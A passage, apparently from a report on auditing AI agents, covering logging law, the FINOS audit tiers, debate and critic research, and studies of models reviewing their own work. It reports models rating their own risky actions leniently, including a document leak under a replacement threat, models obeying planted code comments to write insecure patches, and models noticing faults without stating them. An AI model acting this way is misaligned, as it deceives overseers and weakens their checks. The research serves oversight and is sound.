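The AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law, which has more specific rules on recorders. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant attention from the driver. It requires a recorder that stores each activation and deactivation, each request for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. Every entry must include the date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use.

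These entries mainly help establish whether the person or the system was driving. They do not record what the system perceived or why it chose a manoeuvre. A developer's own logs can contain much more, as a crash that predates the regulation shows.

One night in March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data from the car's automated driving system to reconstruct how the software had classified her, and published its report in 2019.

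| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary and outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Again treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Kept changing its prediction of her path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
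| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised a dangerous situation, but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised the company's safety practices. A recorder limited to the events in Regulation 157 would have shown that the system was active and that the car hit something, but not why the system reacted late.

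Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. It told the NTSB that the new version would have detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking about four seconds before impact. This was a counterfactual replay with the software changed, but the result came from Uber's own simulation.

The classifications in Uber's logs were also better evidence than most chains of thought, because the driving software used them to predict her path.

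### The four FINOS tiers

Financial firms have more detailed guidance, though it is voluntary. FINOS divides agent auditing into four tiers and asks firms to record which tier they chose for each use and why.

| Tier | Intended use | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work with human oversight | Basic security events and the reasons for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, times, tool calls and final decisions |
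| 2 | Regulated or customer-facing decisions | Also the agent's reasoning, written out before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Also the full business and customer context, in tamper-evident storage |

The invoice agent handles payments of up to 50,000 euros on its own, so it belongs in Tier 3. For replay, however, the largest step is from Tier 0 to Tier 1. Tier 1 is designed to let a firm reproduce a problem in a test environment, and FINOS describes it as enough to reconstruct what happened but not why.

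FINOS considers Tiers 0 and 1 inadequate under Article 12 for high-risk systems in Annex III, and Tier 3 sufficient. Its rejection of the lower tiers is stricter than the article's wording, at least for Tier 1, because Article 12 does not mention reasoning. Following FINOS's advice may still be prudent for a bank that does not want to be the first to litigate the question.

FINOS warns that when a model's provider hides the reasoning text, complete capture is impossible and a firm cannot fully comply with Tier 3, the top tier. It tells firms to document this limitation. A firm can still ask the model for a written justification before each tool call, as Tier 2 suggests, but the justification may leave out what the hidden reasoning contained.

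FINOS also warns that logs which only the operator can produce formally comply with Article 12 but weaken its purpose. The article does not require tamper-evident storage. Outsiders may also be unable to see a company's records at all, a separate problem that became acute in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

### Long retention and data protection

The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, even though an auditor would like them to keep everything for years. The Omnibus restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so a company cannot treat the logging duty as permission to store whatever it likes.

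The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete data if another law requires the company to keep it, or if the company needs it for a legal claim. If Article 12 explicitly required logging the full input, a company could cite it when refusing to delete an email. But Article 12 is vague, and a complete transcript goes well beyond what it clearly requires. A company that wants to keep one for later replay will have to justify it on other grounds and set a suitable time limit.

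The draft ISO/IEC 24970 standard reflects the same tension. According to VDE, it reserves long-term storage for logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory purposes, and allows outsiders access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them once they no longer need them.

Partial deletion can reconcile some of these demands. A company could keep the order of events and a hash of each document for several years, but delete the documents after six months. An auditor could still see from the log that the agent read an email before it paid, and anyone with a copy of the email could check it against the hash. But without the documents, nobody could replay the run or send the same input to the model again.

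Replacing names and account numbers with invented ones keeps more of the text usable, but it may change details that affected the decision. If the company replaces both the old and the new account number with the same placeholder, it erases the clearest sign of the fraud. While the originals still exist, an auditor can check for this by running both versions several times and comparing the decisions.

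### Whether the law recognises self-review

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require these systems to review their own decisions, and it gives companies no legal credit if they do. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it, and a second copy of the model would not count as one of them.

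Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Regulation 157 requires cars to record events, but does not require the driving system to criticise its own choices.

A company may still use self-critique within its monitoring. Automated monitoring is one of the triggers for a log entry under the draft logging standard, so a provider could also record the model's objections. The people who receive those objections would remain legally responsible, and the value of self-critique would depend on how many faulty payments the model catches.

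## Training models to criticise their own answers

Researchers began studying machine criticism long before AI agents handled tasks such as paying invoices. They wanted to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check, and hoped that people could recognise flaws they had missed once a critic pointed them out. Experiments from before 2025 used much weaker models than today's, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. But they also showed that critics fail to mention some faults and invent others, and auditors still face both problems.

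### Debate between two copies of a model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model by having two copies of it debate. Each copy answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without running a debate.

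In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of objections to a claim they can check, without hearing every argument about the two places. In the invoice case, Alice might defend the 48,000-euro payment by saying that it matched a purchase order. Bob would answer that the account had changed three days earlier and that nobody had phoned the supplier. The judge could then check those two claims instead of reading the whole transcript.

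In theory, longer debates let the same judge settle harder questions. Suppose the judge is a simple program H. With one debater, H can check whether an answer x to question q holds up. With an opponent, H can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some answer x survives every possible objection y. Each further exchange adds another layer. For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Bob says which half of the range she has miscounted, she gives a count for each part of that half, and after about 30 such steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can solve every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, but they present this only as an analogy for debates between real models.

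The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." It also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, that training finds good strategies, and that judges follow the arguments instead of their existing beliefs.

The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. Neither side could lie about a pixel. In an audit, a decision record can serve the same purpose as the pixels, because a debater who quotes the supplier file can't change what it contains.

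### When neither side can find the faulty step

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing why. Suppose Alice defends a company's annual result with 10,000 calculations, one of which contains an error. Bob can see that the total is impossible but not which calculation is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one. If Bob picks one at random, he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the error. Alice may not know where it is either. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, and it remains the main theoretical objection to debate.

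Later protocols are designed to reduce the honest debater's work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. In 2025, the same three researchers introduced *prover-estimator debate* to address obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second debater can express doubt without locating the error.

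These results are theoretical and don't show that real models will behave as the protocols require. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this safety argument needs further assumptions about obfuscated arguments. The invoice is an easier case because the fault can be found by comparing two dates.

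### Model critiques of summaries in 2022

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested a much simpler form of criticism, with one objection and no reply. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-3-style models on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was actually set in a video game.

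The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those with help found about 50% more faults. People working alone criticised 54% of the summaries that the same model had written, and people with help criticised 78%.

A longer list of faults could mean that people had accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw, and later asked those writers whether the reviewers had found it. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so they still missed more than half of the flaws. The share of objections that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it.

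Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general.

### Faults that a model recognises but does not state

The same study compared how well a model could recognise a poor answer with how well it could explain the fault. The model wrote two summaries and estimated the probability that each contained a flaw:

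score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers selected summaries in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary with the lower score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious fault. If the scores pick better summaries than the critiques do, the model has some information about quality that its critiques leave out.

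The scores did pick better summaries than the critiques, and the gap was about the same in small and large models. The scores also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A score can also be accurate without reflecting a specific fault. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the style of a person who tends to write weak summaries.

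This gap makes an empty list of objections ambiguous to an auditor. If the agent lists no objections to Thursday's payment, the payment may be fine, or the model may have detected a problem without stating it. The auditor can ask the model separately for the probability that the payment was faulty, and have a person check any payment with a high probability and no stated objection. But a probability is weaker evidence than an objection, because it doesn't identify which document to open. OpenAI has also experimented with rewarding models for admitting faults.

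More recent reasoning models show signs of the same gap. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's chain of thought. The reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. The researchers suggest that the model had detected the error without mentioning it. They also found that strengthening a pattern in the model's internal activity made the model recognise more errors, though this requires access to its internals.

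### Inserted bugs and invented bugs

Two years after the summary study, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

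Programmers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained ChatGPT's own bugs, and in more than 80% when the bugs had been inserted. The models also caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each task.

CriticGPT also found problems in work that people had approved. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT raised a problem, a second person reviewed the example alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" examples.

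However, CriticGPT reported invented bugs and trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, their software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

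A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which reported more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's list and deleted its mistakes did better than the critic alone at any setting, catching about as many bugs and reporting fewer invented ones.

The code samples were short, and inserted bugs differ from the ones models produce naturally, but later studies found the same trade-off. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), a model checked a code reviewer's comments before anyone saw them. In the best version of the system, this check cut one measure of false alarms from 87.8% to 75.4%, but the share of key bugs found also fell, from 31.1% to 20%.

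A critic's invented faults do the most damage when someone acts on them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 18 of the correct ones (35%). When asked to revise them, it repeated the correct answer in 15 cases and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 answers, it would have been less accurate than with no review. An auditor who reversed every payment the critic objected to would have the same problem.

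### Debate and critique with weaker judges

By 2024, experiments on debate had produced mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, because they could quote the important passages. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrank when the judge could see the text too. An auditor with a complete decision record is much like a judge who can read the text.

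Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, in a separate role, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions that the strong model defended without a critic, a set-up called *consultancy*. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

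| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's miss rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and its false alarm rate stayed about the same. These critics were clearly better than their judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the study supports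 a method that takes little compute, since a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Debate may also help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise is no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0). Weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way.

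The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

A persuasive model can make a judge less accurate when no opponent argues against it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants (models that argue unopposed) and made more mistakes as a result. The same could happen to a finance director who reads only the agent's defence of its payment.

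### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users. It can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas earlier reviewers often saw only the changed lines. This access helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

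The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code.

OpenAI takes the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer still works on code from the same underlying model. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because an author may change code in response to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and neither figure includes bugs that the reviewer missed. In a test with known bugs, the reviewer's ability to find them fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less computation. That test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't reveal any that both people and the reviewer had missed.

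Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accept more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth its cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Flagged payments can be worth checking even when most of the flags are wrong. In the earlier example, eight of 58 flagged payments were faulty. Suppose each faulty payment would lose 48,000 euros, a phone call costs 20 euros and an unnecessary delay costs 50. Each flag is then worth about 6,560 euros on average after these costs. By contrast, a comment about a typo in someone's private notes may not be worth reading even if it is correct.

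OpenAI uses a more sensitive reviewer while training its coding models, because no programmer has to read the reviewer's comments. The company also warns that teams could treat a review with no comments as proof that code is safe.

### What an instruction to attack adds

A neutral request leaves open whether there is a fault. The prompt in *Double-Checker* (2025), for example, asks a model to examine each step of its solution and conclude "right" or "wrong". An adversarial request tells the model to build a case against the decision. A *premortem* goes further by telling the model that a plan has already failed and asking why, as *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) explains. For Thursday's payment, the auditor could write, "Assume the money went to a fraudster. How did it happen?" This would direct the model's attention to the change of account, which a routine check of the invoice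 might miss. But the model could also invent a plausible fraud for a sound payment.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested an adversarial critic on 500 insurance cases. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted a recommendation. A second copy, acting as a sceptical internal reviewer, had to check every stated fact, look for broken rules and test the recommendation against at least one hypothetical scenario. If it reported no problems, it had to justify that conclusion. The first copy then revised its recommendation once.

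Accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, and the rate of unsupported claims fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. The system wrongly recommended accepting 5 risky policies, down from 18. However, Roy and Singh compared the critic only with no review. A neutral reviewer with the same documents and the same chance to request a revision might have done just as well.

Harsh instructions can also greatly increase false alarms. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models given an aggressive review prompt rejected an average of 63.8% of the research proposals the benchmark labels sound. Some rejections may have been correct, because the human reviewers behind the benchmark can miss flaws. But the rate was still 61.3% for proposals whose papers had earned an oral or spotlight presentation.

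A model may also give in to its own criticism. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) measured how often two small models changed their answers when challenged. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen ended with the correct answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. Both often gave in even when the objection was wrong. If an agent that gives in this easily says it should have held the payment, that is weak evidence that the payment was wrong.

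Asking the models to reflect on their answers did not solve this, so Abbasloo and Cheng trained them to judge objections. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, and then decides whether the objection holds before giving a final answer. It is rewarded for correct answers and for correctly judging the objection, but not for the objection itself. It is penalised equally for abandoning a correct answer and for rejecting a valid objection that would have corrected a wrong one.

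When challenged, the models gave up a smaller share of their correct answers than models trained in more usual ways. The difference averaged 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma. When the researchers removed the content of the objections from the training, along with the rewards that depended on it, roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. This suggests that the models learned more from specific objections than from a bare instruction to reconsider, at least on questions whose answers a program can check.

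## Experiments on models reviewing their own work

Few companies train a special critic. Most ask the agent, or another copy of the same model, to check the agent's work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse. The models they tested were far weaker than today's, but later experiments have helped to explain why self-review fails.

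A model may approve a faulty payment because it is lenient towards its own work. In that case, it would have objected if the payment had looked like someone else's. Or it may not recognise the fault, and would approve the same payment from anyone. An auditor can reduce leniency by changing how the harness presents the decision. If the model doesn't recognise the fault, the auditor needs to give it better information or use a different reviewer.

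### Rating one action from three positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues isolated leniency by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. A conversation with a model alternates between user *turns*, which contain requests and documents, and assistant turns, which contain the model's own output. The researchers compared three arrangements, illustrated here with the invoice example.

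| Arrangement | Where the action appears | Request in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's turn of a new conversation | "Here is a proposed payment. How risky is it?" |
| Later turn | In an earlier assistant turn | "How risky was the payment you just made?" |
| Same turn | In the answer that also contains the rating | "Handle this invoice, then rate the risk of what you did." |

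The researchers also varied where the action came from. In *on-policy* tests, the model rated an action it had produced. In *off-policy* tests, the action came from another model or a person, and the researchers could paste it into an assistant turn as if the rater had written it. This let them check whether a model's rating depends only on where the text appears or also on whether the model wrote it.

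The main experiments used four datasets:

- **Code correctness.** Models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and rated whether each patch was correct. The benchmark's own tests supplied the true answer.
- **Code risk.** The researchers added comments to the same software that appeared to come from its maintainers and asked for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every patch contained a security flaw.
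- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 fixed situations. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake malware warnings and genuine system messages.
- **Leaks by email.** An AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The paper gives the number of models as ten but lists eleven. The models are from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

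### How much accuracy the models lost

Khullar and colleagues used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

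GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it was asked in a later turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means the ratings put about one in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, eight in a later turn, and 11 in the same turn.

Ratings rose more for the failing patches than for the passing ones, so a developer could not compensate just by requiring a higher score for approval. A higher threshold would catch some of the bad patches only by rejecting more good ones. It would have worked if all the ratings had risen by the same amount, because their order would have stayed the same.

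In one code-risk setting, self-attribution made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions. In extreme cases from the email tests, Claude Opus 4 rated a real leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In fresh contexts, the researchers told each model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author, and the model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. An auditor who opens a new conversation therefore doesn't need to hide who made the payment. The researchers tried these labels only in fresh contexts, so the experiment doesn't show whether attributing the decision to another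 model within the original conversation would remove the leniency.

Changing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget had no consistent effect on its leniency towards insecure code. The bias sometimes weakened when the chain of thought was longer, perhaps because the action then looked less like the model's own work.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks. They did not study agents that work through many turns, or what happens when the harness compacts a long conversation. The invoice agent changed the supplier file on Monday and paid on Thursday, so the results don't show how leniently it would judge Monday's change by Thursday.

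### Why tests on other models' actions overrate a self-reviewer

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples with known answers, because they can reuse the set for every new model. But most of those examples come from people or other models, so they don't show how the reviewer treats its own work.

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches. Its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn arrangements, even when the patches appeared as Claude's own earlier output. These results alone would suggest that asking a follow-up question works as well as starting a new conversation. GPT-5 scored only 0.89 and 0.92, and differences between the two models could explain some of the gap. But GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a fresh context, which suggests that it was able to judge the patches well.

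An off-policy test can even get the direction of the bias wrong. When ten models rated fixed essays for harmfulness, only three were more lenient when the essays were presented as their own. The other seven were stricter, Gemma 3 27B by an average of 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. However, the bias also appeared in the computer-use dataset, where none of the actions came from the rater, so off-policy tests don't always miss it.

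Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are faulty. Its developer has found that the agent misses 20% of the faults in other models' work, so it expects ten faulty decisions to get through. If the agent misses half of its own faults, 25 get through. The table assumes a 4% false alarm rate in both cases.

| | Expected from the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| Faulty decisions flagged | 40 | 25 |
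| Faulty decisions passed | 10 | 25 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 38 | 38 |
| Total flags for staff to check | 78 | 63 |
| Faulty share of the passed decisions | 1.1% | 2.7% |

The weaker review produces fewer flags, and the company could easily take this, wrongly, as a sign that its agent is working well. A small spot check might not correct the mistake. In a random sample of 100 decisions that passed review, staff would find about one fault if the review worked as well as expected and about three given how it actually performs, and chance alone could produce that difference. Staff would learn more for the same effort by testing the reviewer on known faults from the agent's past work.

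Follow-up questions remain attractive because they cost less, since the server can reuse the KV cache from the original conversation.

### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

Where a mistake appears also affects whether a model corrects it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't come from ignorance of arithmetic.

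The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors by language models. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A value of zero means that the position makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The results for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, show how this works.

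| Problems | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Genuine model errors | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

Across 14 open-weight models that did not use extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error when prompted to reconsider.

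Tsui traces the problem to training data. Collections of model answers written for ordinary training typically contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from such a collection reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

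This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that more reasoning did not cure leniency, because the two studies tested different behaviour. Tsui inserted an error and checked whether the model recovered while it was still writing. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to judge a finished action, and the bias was strongest when the model had chosen the action itself. A reasoning model may therefore be able to correct an error like "1 + 1 = 3" and still approve a payment it has just decided to make.

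The blind spot also looks much less important for errors that models make naturally. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. Moving these mistakes out of the model's own reply usually wasn't enough, as the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The models may have lacked the knowledge to solve the problems, although a direct request to look for faults might have uncovered more.

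For this reason, Tsui warns against treating 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separately tested how well models detect, locate and correct their own errors. Three older models each solved the same 500 school mathematics problems and then reviewed their own wrong solutions, 346 in total. In separate tests, the model had to say whether each solution was correct, find the faulty step, and produce a corrected answer. The last column of the table shows the results when models were allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

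| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint | Corrected in repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude corrected more errors than it detected. It may sometimes have reached the right answer by solving the problem again, without recognising what had been wrong. An auditor who assessed Claude by its corrected answers would overestimate its value as a reviewer, because it had judged about 90% of its wrong solutions to be correct.

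The detection prompt presented each solution without naming its author. Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship explicitly had little effect, so naming the author would probably not have changed the results much. Detection rates ranged from 10% to 82%, so an auditor can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

GPT-3.5's high detection rate is harder to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions and so did not measure false alarms. The repeated rounds have a similar weakness, since the study didn't count how many correct answers the models would have changed to wrong ones by trying again.

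In the "hint" condition, the model first named the step it thought was faulty, then used that hint to try to correct the solution. The hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. Li nevertheless concludes that hints hurt all three models. In an audit, a reviewer that wrongly blames the purchase order for the 48,000-euro payment could similarly draw attention away from the change of account.

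Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its unaided correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied mistakes closer to an agent's work, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering a wrong value. Claude 3.5 scored 81.6% at detecting the mistakes but 55.7% at naming their type, while GPT-4o scored 78.7% and 69.7%. These models are old. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate many of the mistakes, so the scores mostly measure how well a model reviews errors that aren't its own.

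### Whether a new session helps

If a model is lenient on its own work because of the original conversation, reviewing the work in a new conversation should help. Song tested this in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, for 150 errors in all. The same model then reviewed each document three times in each of four ways, for 360 reviews.

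Precision is the share of reported faults that match a planted one, and recall is the share of planted faults that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages across the reviews. The p-values compare each F1 score with that of the new session containing only the finished piece.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
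| New session, finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Their actual recall may be somewhat higher, because a simple program matched reported errors to planted ones by location and keywords.

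The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed a clear advantage over a single self-review. Song later re-examined the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions from one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The experiment hadn't kept the raw responses, so nobody could confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output, and the updated version excludes that run. With it included, the advantage would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043). *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) likewise treats the comparison with a single self-review as unresolved.

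The result is also harder to interpret because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the matching program compared the reported faults with Korean descriptions and may have scored the English reviews too low.

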